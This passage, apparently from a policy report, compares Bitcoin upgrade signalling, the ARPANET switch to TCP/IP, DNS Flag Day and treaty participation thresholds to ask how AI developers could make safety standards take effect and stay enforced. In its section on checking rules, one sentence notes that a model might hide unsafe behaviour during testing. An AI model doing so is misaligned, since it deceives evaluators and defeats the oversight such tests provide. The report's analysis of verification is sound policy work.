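Six years later, when Taproot activated, outsiders could compare signals with behaviour. b10c's *Monitoring Taproot Activation* follows the first blocks after the rule took effect. F2Pool found the first and AntPool the second. Neither block included payments that spent Taproot coins, although plenty were waiting by the second. Both pools had signalled, and according to b10c both had upgraded their nodes. Block 709,635, from Foundry, then included all 16 Taproot payments waiting on b10c's node. Four other pools soon included some too.

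F2Pool and AntPool were therefore not ready to process Taproot payments on the first day, five months after lock-in. It is harder to tell whether they were ready to enforce the rule. Bitcoin Optech suspected false signalling but acknowledged that the pools might have used an upgraded node to decide which chain to extend while assembling their own blocks with older or custom software. In that case they were doing what they had signalled they would do, and only forgoing some fees. Only a block that broke the rule would have shown which pools were enforcing it, and a miner that made one stood to lose about $400,000.

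F2Pool's later statements suggest that it doesn't treat the mark purely as a readiness report. In December 2026 a group of developers announced that it was working on signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. According to The Block's *F2Pool cofounder backs post-quantum bitcoin upgrade as developers target January proposals* (2026), Chun Wang of F2Pool said the pool would be willing to signal for a proposal that was well designed, useful and provably secure, which are all criteria of merit. F2Pool had mined 17% of the previous month's blocks, enough to keep a change below a 90% threshold on its own. A mandatory window might get F2Pool's mark sooner, but the mark would no longer show what the pool thought of the proposal, and it would still not show whether the pool's systems worked.

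Designers can make a label harder to fake if anyone who uses it must also do at least one thing that the upgrade requires. Under BIP 34, for example, a block with the new label also had to state its position in the chain correctly. This would not have prevented the 2015 failure, when miners could label their own blocks correctly without checking other miners' blocks.

### Rehearsing the change

The engineers who ran the ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, found a more direct test of readiness. In 1981 Jon Postel published a plan, RFC 801, for replacing the network's old communication protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. During the transition, some machines would run both protocols and relay traffic between machines that ran only one. Every site had more than a year's notice, but many were slow to act.

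Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, recalled that the operators switched NCP off for a day in mid-1982. Sites that already had TCP/IP working could carry on, and the rest lost their connections. Some people still doubted that the deadline was serious, so the operators switched NCP off again for two days in the autumn. They turned it off permanently on 1 January 1983.

A trial like this measures readiness by temporarily shutting off the old connection that unready sites depend on. A site couldn't pass by announcing that it had converted. A site that failed learned which of its programs had stopped working, got its old connection back a day or two later, and had some months to make repairs. The shutdowns also made the final date believable, which a mandatory signalling period can do only if people already expect others to enforce it.

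From December 1982, David Smallberg, a researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, tried to connect to each machine on the network's official list using TCP/IP. He published which ones answered for remote login, file transfer and mail. His surveys provided another kind of evidence, a record of what worked on the day he tried it. Site managers could see their own failures alongside everyone else's. Cerf and several colleagues later wrote that the switch had gone surprisingly smoothly, although some people involved wore badges saying they had survived it.

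The ARPANET's operators could do this because they controlled the equipment that carried everyone's messages. The Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has no such operator. Some of its servers failed to answer queries that used an extension dating from 1999. For years, the programs that sent these queries had worked around the failures by waiting and then resending them in a simpler form. This slowed the system and meant that the owners of faulty servers did not have to fix them.

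The makers of the main programs, together with large operators such as Google and Cloudflare, agreed to stop doing this from 1 February 2019, a date they called DNS Flag Day. New versions of the programs would treat a server that didn't answer as dead, and websites that relied on it could become unreachable. The organisers put up a public website where anyone could enter a domain name and test whether its servers would work with the new versions.

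In both DNS Flag Day and mandatory signalling, the parties who checked others' work agreed on a date and refused what didn't comply. But DNS Flag Day required a server to answer a real query correctly, so its owner gained nothing by merely declaring support. The organisers also had influence that BIP-110's supporters lacked, because website owners could hardly ignore the companies that so many people used to look up site addresses.

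Bitcoin's developers try out changes on test networks, separate chains whose coins are meant to be worthless. *Who Pays to Mine Bitcoin's Play Money?* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) describes the launch in November of Testnet5, where volunteers are testing four proposed rule changes. A wallet developer might discover there that the program counts a deposit twice, before any customer loses money. But developers learn little from a test network about how a large mining pool will behave when real income is at stake. The miners who skipped their checks in 2015 did so to gain a few seconds in a race for valuable coins, and nobody has much reason to take that shortcut for free coins.

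A brief trial on the main chain, with nodes enforcing a new rule for a day and then dropping it, would be closer to the ARPANET's shutdowns. But it would carry most of the risk of the real change, because an unready miner could split the chain during the trial. A rehearsal is much easier to arrange when one party's failure doesn't spread to the others, as on the ARPANET, where an unready site mostly harmed itself.

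### Who a forced deadline can move

A mandatory signalling period works best on parties that don't object to the change but have put it off. It gives them a deadline, and the threat of a rejected block may get the attention of a manager who has ignored every reminder. Adding the mark takes almost no effort, so most of them will probably do it, but a busy operator can also add the mark and postpone getting the system ready, unless something else tests the system before the rule applies.

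Determined opponents are different because they can refuse together. If only a few miners refuse, the enforcing chain outgrows theirs and they lose money, but if most refuse, the enforcing chain is left with few miners, as happened in August 2026. Mandatory signalling could not create the support that the 2.53% had already shown to be missing, but it revealed the disagreement at the first block of the window, nearly a month before the data limits were due to apply.

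A group that wants a common rule could first have every member run it for a few days under observation, publish what broke, and only then require members to signal readiness by a deadline. Each member's signal would then reflect something the others had seen it do. For AI developers, the signal would be a signed statement of compliance by a fixed date, and somebody would still have to examine the testing itself, for instance through an audit.

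## Treaties that take effect at a threshold

Governments make threshold commitments to one another, although no court or police force can easily compel a state to keep a treaty. A government usually signs the text to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies it by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Under most large treaties, the duties start only when enough governments have ratified, and the day they start is called the treaty's entry into force. If too few ratify, the treaty usually stays pending, with no deadline that releases those that did.

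### Counting states and counting shares

Many environmental treaties have a double threshold: to take effect, they require both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of whatever the treaty regulates. The table gives three examples, drawn from UNEP's *Article 16* for the Montreal Protocol, the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, and the International Maritime Organization's announcement about the Ballast Water Convention (IMO, 2016).

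| Treaty | States needed | Share needed | Threshold met | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of world consumption of the regulated chemicals in 1986 | By 1 January 1989 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 18 November 2004 | 16 February 2005 |
| Ballast Water Convention, 2004 | 30 | 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage | 8 September 2016 | 8 September 2017 |

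Suppose six AI developers have 35%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the computing power used to train large models. If a standard takes effect once any four sign, the four smallest developers can bring it into force with only 40% of the computing power. Requiring signatories to have 70% of the computing power prevents this, but it also gives the largest developer a veto, because the other five have only 65%. Under this rule, any group of developers with more than 30% can block the standard by not signing. The equivalent share was 45% for Kyoto and a third for Montreal.

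### Kyoto and Russia's veto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to bring their combined greenhouse gas emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to the text published by the Parliament of Australia. Developing countries could join but had no target. Ratifications reached the required 55 states when Iceland ratified on 23 May 2002, but only three of those states (Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland) had targets to meet.

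Reaching the required share took another two and a half years. Many industrialised countries waited until negotiators had settled the detailed rules at Marrakesh in November 2001, and the United Nations credits that agreement with leading to the later ratifications. All fifteen members of the European Union ratified on 31 May 2002, and Japan followed four days later. China, India and Brazil ratified that August, but this did not raise the share, which covered only industrialised countries.

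The United States had signed in 1998 but never ratified. It accounted for about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the threshold, so the other industrialised countries could together reach 64%. Russia accounted for about 17%, and without it the rest could reach only about 47%. Because the United States stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia.

When Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol, it declared that it expected serious consequences for its economy but had taken into account that the treaty could enter into force only if Russia ratified (UN Treaty Collection). More than 120 states had already ratified by then. Russia also declared that it would decide whether to take part after 2012 after seeing the outcome of further negotiations.

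Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period for meeting its target. The protocol stayed in force for everyone else because the threshold applied only to its start.

A threshold that applies only once also weakens the protection against free-riding. In the dilemma version of the six-developer example, a threshold of six keeps each developer pivotal only until the standard takes effect. After that, a developer that leaves gets 5 instead of 3.5. The developers could instead agree that the standard lapses whenever membership falls below the threshold. Each would then remain pivotal, but a single departure, even an accidental one, would end the standard for all six.

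### Twelve years without a date

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable. When they release it at their destination, they can also release non-native plants and animals. Zebra mussels spread this way from the Black Sea to North America, where they clogged water pipes. The Ballast Water Convention requires ships to manage the water to prevent this, and most need an onboard treatment system to comply.

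The obstacle was tonnage, since the convention had 52 parties when it met its conditions and needed only 30. Seatrade Maritime's *IMO ballast water convention to come into force in 2017* describes it as having been very close to meeting them for several years. When Indonesia ratified in November 2015, the tonnage total seemed to have passed the required 35%, but Indonesia's fleet turned out to be smaller than documented, according to Maritime Cyprus. Finland's transport ministry did not know whether Finland's accession would be enough. In a statement reported by PortNews, it said that the conditions were close to being met and that the IMO would have to calculate the tonnage. Finland's accession brought the total to 35.1441%.

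If a threshold is set as a share, the parties therefore need to agree on how to measure it as well as on the number. Ships are listed on public registers, but AI developers' computing power would be harder to measure because much of the information is confidential and the totals can change within months.

Shipowners had to prepare without knowing when the rules would apply. An owner who installed a system early would pay for it years before the law required it and might find that regulators didn't accept that model, while an owner who waited lost nothing as long as the treaty was not in force. Manufacturers did develop systems, and in 2016 the IMO cited more than 60 approved ones. But Maritime Cyprus reported that owners were deeply concerned about how systems were approved, after 12 years of uncertainty over when the treaty would take effect.

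Finland's accession gave owners 12 months' notice. According to ABS's *IMO's BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017* (2016), ships built from the day the convention took effect would need a ballast water treatment system immediately, while existing ships could wait until they next renewed a pollution certificate. In July 2017 the IMO's members gave many existing ships up to two more years. The delay suggests many owners weren't ready, but it can't show how many would have prepared sooner if they had known the date.

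The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem by setting a start date of 1 January 1989 in its text. If too few states had ratified by then, it would have taken effect 90 days after enough had. Companies could plan more than a year ahead for a particular day, and governments had a focal point for ratifying. Developers could do the same by combining a threshold with an earliest start date, and adding a minimum notice period in case the last signature needed comes late.

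### How high to set the minimum

Negotiators choose these thresholds themselves, and even countries that may want to free-ride can have reason to agree to one. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model the choice as a three-stage game in which countries agree on a minimum number of members, decide individually whether to join, and then choose their emissions. In equilibrium, some of the countries form a treaty, and the minimum keeps them from leaving. Even a country that hopes to stay out can gain from a higher minimum, because more of the others then have to cut their emissions.

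McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested a similar idea on 72 people in groups of six, over 20 rounds. Each round, participants had 10 units, which they could give up to produce a benefit for everyone in the group. In the simplest version, each person gained 4.5 units from a contribution, so anyone who gave alone lost 5.5. The group first voted on how many members an agreement needed and adopted the number with the most votes. People then joined or stayed out, and could see how many others had already decided. If enough joined, the software made everyone who had joined contribute.

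When every contribution was useful, groups chose to require all six members in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six joined in 82 of those. Groups earned 87.5% of the maximum on average. McEvoy and colleagues contrast this with three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no minimum, where groups earned between 22% and 60.5%. Those experiments also differed in other ways.

In other sessions only the first three contributions produced any benefit, so the best arrangement had three members and three free-riders. Groups chose a minimum of three members in 59 of 120 rounds, but agreements formed in only 28 of those. In the version with equal benefits, three members would have earned 13.5 each and the outsiders 23.5, while everyone earned 10 if the agreement failed. Some people gave up the extra 3.5 they would have earned as members rather than let others earn so much more. In 18 of the 31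 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that minimum. Groups formed six-member agreements in 22 rounds, wasting three contributions each time. Earnings averaged 68.7% of the maximum.

A lower threshold did not help in another experiment either. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested three rules in groups of four people. The first required all four to join, the second required three, and the third required all four but lowered the requirement to three if that failed. If all four joined, each ended with 1.6 times their starting money. If three joined and the fourth gave nothing, each member ended with 1.2 times their starting money and the outsider with 2.2 times.

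Groups did best when they had to be unanimous or had to try unanimity first. Requiring only three of the four people to join did not produce more agreements. But many groups did form three-member agreements when they could, so they tolerated one free-rider among four more readily than McEvoy's participants tolerated three among six.

Both experiments favour high thresholds when the group is small and everybody gains from full membership. They are less informative about a group in which one party doesn't want the agreement. If Kyoto had required every industrialised country to ratify, the United States would have stopped it. The experiments also enforced contributions perfectly, so no member could help meet the minimum and then leave, as Canada did.

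### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol regulates chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text, printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), capped members' consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, at 80% of those levels from mid-1993, and at 50% from mid-1998. Poorer countries that used little could delay each step by ten years.

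The text also limited trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year of entry into force, members had to stop importing the chemicals from them. A ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, was to follow. Another rule discouraged exports to non-members. A country's consumption was calculated as production plus imports minus exports, so if it made 100 tonnes and exported 30, it had consumed 70. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if the 30 tonnes went to one of them, all 100 counted against its limit.

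Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that these provisions turned a dilemma into a coordination game. In Gorecki's (2019) account of the argument, countries in a voluntary agreement have reason to contribute very little because nobody will punish them for it. Under the Montreal Protocol, what a country wanted to do depended on what others did, because only members could trade in CFCs with other members.

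Suppose the six players in the dilemma are countries, with the same cost of 2.5 and benefit of 1. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, and when two countries stop trading, each loses 1. An outsider gets nothing however many others join, because each new member brings it a benefit of 1 and a trade loss of 1. A country that joins three others gets −0.5, because it also loses trade with the two outsiders. If it joins four others it gets 1.5, and if it joins all five it gets 3.5. Full membership and no membership are now both stable.

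The threshold matters because trade limits hurt members as well as outsiders when few countries have joined. If the treaty takes effect only once five countries have joined, no member has to give up trade with most of the world, and a sixth country has good reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's threshold of two-thirds of world consumption gave early members similar protection.

A trade ban also has to be believable. In the example, the five members would each gain 1 by trading with the sixth despite the ban, and if the sixth expects them to do so, it can stay outside and get 5. Barrett (2008) warns more broadly, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol reduced the legitimacy problem by letting members exempt a non-member from the import bans if it met the same limits and supplied the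 data to prove it.

### Cheap substitutes and large producers

The ozone problem may have been easier to solve than this account suggests. If substitutes for CFCs are cheap enough, a country gains by switching even if nobody else does. In the example, this happens without any trade limits once joining costs less than the country's own benefit of 1. The protocol's preamble notes that some national and regional authorities had already taken measures to control CFC emissions, so at least those authorities can't have needed to wait for everyone else.

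It may also have helped that a few countries made and used most of the chemicals. The drafters evidently thought that as few as eleven states could account for two-thirds of world consumption. Large countries get more of the benefit of their own cuts, and members of a small group can monitor one another more easily. The companies that make the chemicals may even welcome a ban if they expect to sell the substitutes.

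These explanations don't rule out Barrett's. If the cost of joining fell from 2.5 to 1.5, the dilemma would remain without trade limits. With them, a country would gain by joining once three others had joined, rather than four. In his slides, Barrett (2022) suggests investing in research partly to turn a dilemma into a coordination game in this way. Cheap substitutes and large producers probably explain more about why the biggest consumers acted first. The trade limits better explain why smaller countries joined later instead of hosting new CFC factories.

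*Earth stewardship*, a review of environmental policy, credits the threat of trade limits with only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. In *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi criticise recent claims that most sustainability problems are coordination games. The Montreal Protocol therefore gives little reason to assume that a similar rule would work where the cost of complying remains high.

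### After entry into force

None of the thresholds helped keep members to their promises once the duties had begun. Kyoto's threshold delayed the start until Russia ratified, but Canada could still leave with a year's notice. The Ballast Water Convention relies on ships carrying a certificate and a record book, which port inspectors can check. These checks can affect ships from countries that never joined. Freeman, in *Ballast Water Management*, expected that many British ships would have to comply to trade with members such as Germany and the Netherlands, although Britain had not ratified.

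The Montreal Protocol's trade limits applied mainly to countries outside the treaty. The original text left members to decide at their first meeting on procedures and penalties for those that exceeded their own limits. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. A ban on trade with outsiders gives a country a reason to join, but it will stop members from cheating only if the others can detect violations and are willing to apply the ban to violators.

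## What changes when enforcement is weak

Bitcoin has no inspectors or courts, yet miners rarely break a rule once most of the network enforces it. Each node checks every block and ignores invalid ones, so the same check that detects a breach also punishes the miner. AI developers have no comparable mechanism. A company that skipped a promised audit could still release its model, and customers could use it as usual.

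### Bitcoin and AI developers compared

| | Bitcoin miners | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine check the rule? | Yes, every node can run the same test on every block | Only simple parts, such as dates; people have to judge the rest |
| Who sees a breach, and how soon? | Every enforcing node, when the block arrives | The company's own staff first; outsiders perhaps months later, or never |
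| What does a breach bring? | The miner forfeits the reward for the block | The developer keeps its revenue and gains time |
| What measures a party's weight? | Its share of the blocks | Open to dispute: a head count, computing power, revenue or capability |
| What do outsiders gain when others comply? | Very little, if most buyers follow the new rule | A safer industry, and perhaps their rivals' customers |
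| What happens to a late joiner? | Its invalid blocks earn nothing until it upgrades, and then it competes equally | It can sell its models throughout, and it joins with any lead it has gained |

The Bitcoin column describes the case where most miners and buyers want the rule. When few do, as with BIP-110 in August 2026, nodes that enforce the rule can reject other miners' blocks, but those miners lose nothing.

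### Checking the rule

Two blockchain nodes with the same rules should agree on whether a block is valid, because validity depends only on the block's contents and the blocks before it. Parts of an AI standard could be checked the same way. If a standard requires thirty days of outside testing, a computer could confirm that the released model is identical to the one the auditor received thirty days earlier, but not that the auditor tested the right things.

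Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose AI system is safe, because people can use it in practically unlimited ways. A model might also hide unsafe behaviour during testing. A standard can therefore require certain tests, but no program can give a reliable verdict that a model is safe. Navaie also found that none of the ten AI safety papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie assessed it alone, but it suggests that independent checks are not yet routine in the research that such verdicts would draw on.

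Limits on training are harder to check than rules about release. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer could split a large training run among several smaller data centres, and a government that controlled data centres might disguise training as ordinary use of finished models. The more effective checks would take at least two years to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods, including some for finding secret projects. Both papers are about agreements between countries, which can hide more than companies can, so rules among companies may be easier to check.

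### How soon others find out

Detecting a breach doesn't stop it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats detection and punishment as separate steps. It also notes that developing a leading model usually takes several months. An inspector who visits once a year could therefore arrive after the project has finished.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh work out how long progress can stay hidden before restraint fails, assuming each firm threatens to race permanently once it sees the other break away. If the shared danger is low, restraint fails however quickly firms disclose their progress. If the danger is moderate, restraint can last only if hidden progress comes to light soon enough. If the danger is high, restraint can last however long progress stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working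 inside each company could bring hidden progress to light sooner.

A delay in responding to a breach can be harmless at first but dangerous later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that secretly resumes research can advance faster, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months two years later. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the price of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, while doubling the price rules out the agreement from the start.

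If the two countries had equal computing power, the lagging country could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Competing companies may be closer to this case. The figures come from an invented scenario, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact numbers.

### A breach that gains time

A miner that breaks a rule loses income, but a developer that skips a month of testing can use that month to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that compete for one commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the main scenario, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. A common limit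 doesn't change any company's chance if all of them follow it, but a company that secretly violates it gains at the expense of those that comply.

Outsiders gain in the same way. If one company in this model adopts the limit that would be best for all three, the others slow down only partly. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopt it. The company that adopted the limit alone would have only about a 1% chance of winning the prize, according to the model's formula. Gan set the importance of being early to produce an assumed speed of racing, so these numbers are not evidence of how much a real head start helps.

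A miner that upgrades a month late may lose some income but then competes on equal terms, whereas a developer that delays joining a standard by a month may use that time to pull ahead. If the standard then slows everyone equally, it protects that lead. Members could respond by denying late joiners benefits such as shared test results. But permanent exclusion would remove a latecomer's reason to comply and could harm new companies that had no chance to join earlier.

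Bitcoin also measures weight by computing power, and miners who signal for a rule can later use that same power to enforce it by building the chain that follows it. No measure of an AI developer's weight is tied to enforcement in this way. Even if developers agreed to count computing power, they would have to decide whether rented chips belong to the company that uses them or the one that owns them, and whether to include chips that serve customers. And a developer with half of the industry's computing power still could not make a rival's model stop working.

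### The penalty needed

If all six developers in the dilemma version have signed a standard and it applies, a developer that secretly breaks it gets 5 instead of 3.5. The threshold can't prevent this, because the violator's signature still counts toward it.

The violator gains 1.5, so to deter violations, the probability of detection times the penalty must be at least 1.5. If detection is certain, a penalty of 1.5 is enough. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to be 6, and at 10% it has to be 15.

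Such penalties may be impossible to impose. If the other developers can take away at most the violator's whole payoff of 5, the chance of detection has to be at least 30%. A penalty of 6 would leave the violator with −1, which is worse than if nobody had adopted the standard. Developers would probably need a court, or money deposited in advance, to make such a penalty believable.

Auditing mistakes raise the required penalty further. Suppose an auditor catches 25% of violators but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest developers. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 7.5. An honest developer would lose 0.375 on average through false accusations, more than a tenth of what it gains from the standard.

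### When the threat is the end of cooperation

Developers that deal with one another for years may comply without the threat of a fine, because each has future cooperation to lose. Suppose the six developers play the dilemma once per period and abandon the standard for good if they discover a breach. A developer that always complies gets 3.5 in every period. One that cheats and is found out after one period gets 5 once and 0 from then on.

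Let δ be the present value to a developer of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Permanent compliance is then worth 3.5/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 when δ is at least 0.3. If the others take n periods to discover a breach, the violator gets 5 in each of those periods, and compliance holds only if δⁿ is at least 0.3.

| Periods before the others discover a breach | Lowest δ at which compliance holds |
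|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.90 |

A developer that expects someone to gain a decisive lead soon will discount the future more heavily, even if it is otherwise patient, because its rivals may no longer be able to reward or punish it in the next period. Suppose it sees a 30% chance in each period that the race will be settled. Then δ cannot be above 0.7, and the developer will cheat if a breach takes four periods to discover. Cheating may also make it more likely to win, which adds to the temptation.

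Fudenberg and Koh also find that impatience favours racing, but for a different reason. In their model, the danger can grow as the race continues, and impatient firms give less weight to those later stages. Dasdan argues that AI development doesn't meet the conditions under which repeated dealings sustain cooperation, including patience and the ability to see what others do.

Carrying out the threat to end cooperation would also hurt the developers who comply. After one developer cheats, the other five still get 2.5 each from the standard, and they would get nothing if it collapsed. Each could do better by leaving while the rest stayed, so a collapse is plausible, but as a group they would want to restore the standard quickly. If a developer expects the others to forgive it after one period without cooperation, δ has to be at least 0.43 to deter it from cheating, even when they discover the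 breach after a single period.

People seem to respond to unsafe behaviour by behaving unsafely themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. There was also some evidence that participants chose it more often when they were behind. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. If developers behave similarly, one that breaches the standards can expect retaliation, but a single breach, or even a false report of one, could also lead to several more.

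### When full adoption needs no penalty

In the coordination version, full adoption is self-enforcing. Once every developer has adopted the standards, none gains by abandoning them, so even a developer that cares nothing about the future will stay without the threat of a penalty.

This assumes that a developer has to follow the standard to benefit from it. Suppose the benefit is access to the other members' test results, and one developer only pretends to do its own tests. It gets results worth 5 and avoids the cost of 2.5, so it does better by cheating. The members could prevent this by sharing results only with developers whose own results they can check.

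Developers that would all prefer to stop also need to know whether the others have stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms in roughly this position. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

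If the firms in that model can see immediately when a rival stops, neither goes beyond a certain point in any equilibrium, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and follow. But if they learn of a stop slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a type that would never stop, both race until disaster. Stopping is permanent in this model, but a real developer could resume, so its rivals would have to keep checking.

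### A race with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies developers who can choose whether to expose themselves to a penalty. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 units over about 100 rounds. A safe developer gives up 1 unit per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but it risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

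At these speeds the results fall into three regions:

- **Below a 33% risk of disaster**, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Han and colleagues treat unsafe development here as desirable innovation.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, two safe developers do better, but unsafe development tends to spread.
- **Above 78%**, safe development tends to spread without any help.

The middle region contains both a dilemma and a stag hunt. At a risk of 60%, each of two safe developers averages 51 per round in the model, and each of two unsafe ones averages 31. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 61, and being unsafe is the better choice whatever the other does. At a risk of 70%, the lone unsafe developer gets only 46, so two safe developers have no reason to switch. But safe development is still the worse choice for a developer that is unsure what its rival will do.

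Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both do, so it works like a threshold of two out of two. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Safe member | Yes | Safe if the other also commits, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Punishing member | Yes | The same, but punishes a partner that breaks the commitment |
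| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe, with no penalty |

A sanction reduces the cheat's speed, in the main cases from 1.5 to 0.5. With peer sanctions, the developer that punishes also slows down. If the slowdown is small, its speed falls from 1 to 0.7, and it still moves faster than the cheat. If the slowdown is large, its speed falls to 0. With institutional sanctions, an outside body slows the cheat without slowing the other developer, so no member has to punish.

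Han and colleagues then let the more successful strategies spread by imitation. With peer sanctions, open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low. Members who punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the middle region, and independent safe developers dominate when the risk is higher. Commitments work here because members also develop unsafely when a rival refuses to commit, so the rival gains no speed advantage by refusing. Some cheats may survive when punishing them also sets the punisher back a lot.

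For comparison, they tested sanctions on all unsafe development, whether or not a developer had committed. When these sanctions were effective and burdened the punisher little, they suppressed unsafe development even at low risk, where the model counts it as beneficial. When they burdened the punisher heavily, they left a lot of unsafe development in the middle region. Voluntary commitments reduced both problems. Institutional sanctions gave similar results, though a weaker sanction, which only slowed the cheat to a safe developer's speed, was less effective in the middle region.

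The model leaves out much of the enforcement problem because developers or the institution always notice a broken commitment and can punish it. Real companies have no obvious way to slow a rival down, although a supplier of chips or computing services might. In the model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it could harm the public, it would be hard to call unsafe development beneficial at a 30% risk of disaster. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two developers, but they didn't model commitments among larger groups.

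### Standards that may enforce themselves

Some standards may need no formal penalty because customers may leave a developer that has broken a promise, and employees may resign. In the dilemma version, these reactions have to lower the violator's payoff by only 1.5 if the breach is certain to become public. A company whose buyers are hospitals or banks might easily lose that much.

Employees can also make detection more likely. If fifty people know about a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The penalty needed then falls to 3.8. But employees who own shares in the company may be reluctant to report a breach, and the company can limit how many of them know.

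Developers also share the danger, so in the model by Fudenberg and Koh a firm that pauses can rely partly on its rival's wish to survive. Gan finds that if speed did not affect who wins the commercial prize, self-interest would lead the three companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 0.33% without any agreement. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the risk at full speed were 25% rather than 75%, they would cut the share only to 5.2%.

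Based on Gan's model, one way to remove the reward for speed is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. But real companies would be tempted to keep some findings private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

People may respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants whose risk of losing their winnings could reach 90% were no more cautious than those whose risk could reach 60%. Real developers have more to lose and more time to think, but they disagree about how large the danger is.

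Reputation and shared danger are most likely to keep developers compliant when a standard takes little time to follow and a breach is easy to see. For example, publishing an auditor's report with every release may delay developers only slightly, and anyone can notice a missing report. A limit on research inside the company is much harder to sustain through reputation and shared danger alone, because complying can make a developer fall behind its competitors, and outsiders may learn of a breach only when the resulting model appears.

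## Developers' policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer can lose its lead by complying with a safety standard, so some developers have made their policies depend on what rivals do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve published safety policies and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found that nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting development. Such promises can be expensive to keep, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of theirs conditional on other developers' conduct.

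A developer with a threshold commitment adopts a safeguard if enough others do, whereas a developer with an escape clause already has the safeguard and may relax it if another developer does without. The difference matters most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. If the policies require proof of rivals' behavior, a developer with a threshold commitment doesn't have to adopt the safeguard during that uncertainty, but one with an escape clause has to keep it.

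### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI updated its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". This escape clause has four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

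The Decoder reports that an internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision. Management, which would benefit from lighter requirements, would therefore probably also decide whether a rival had triggered the clause.

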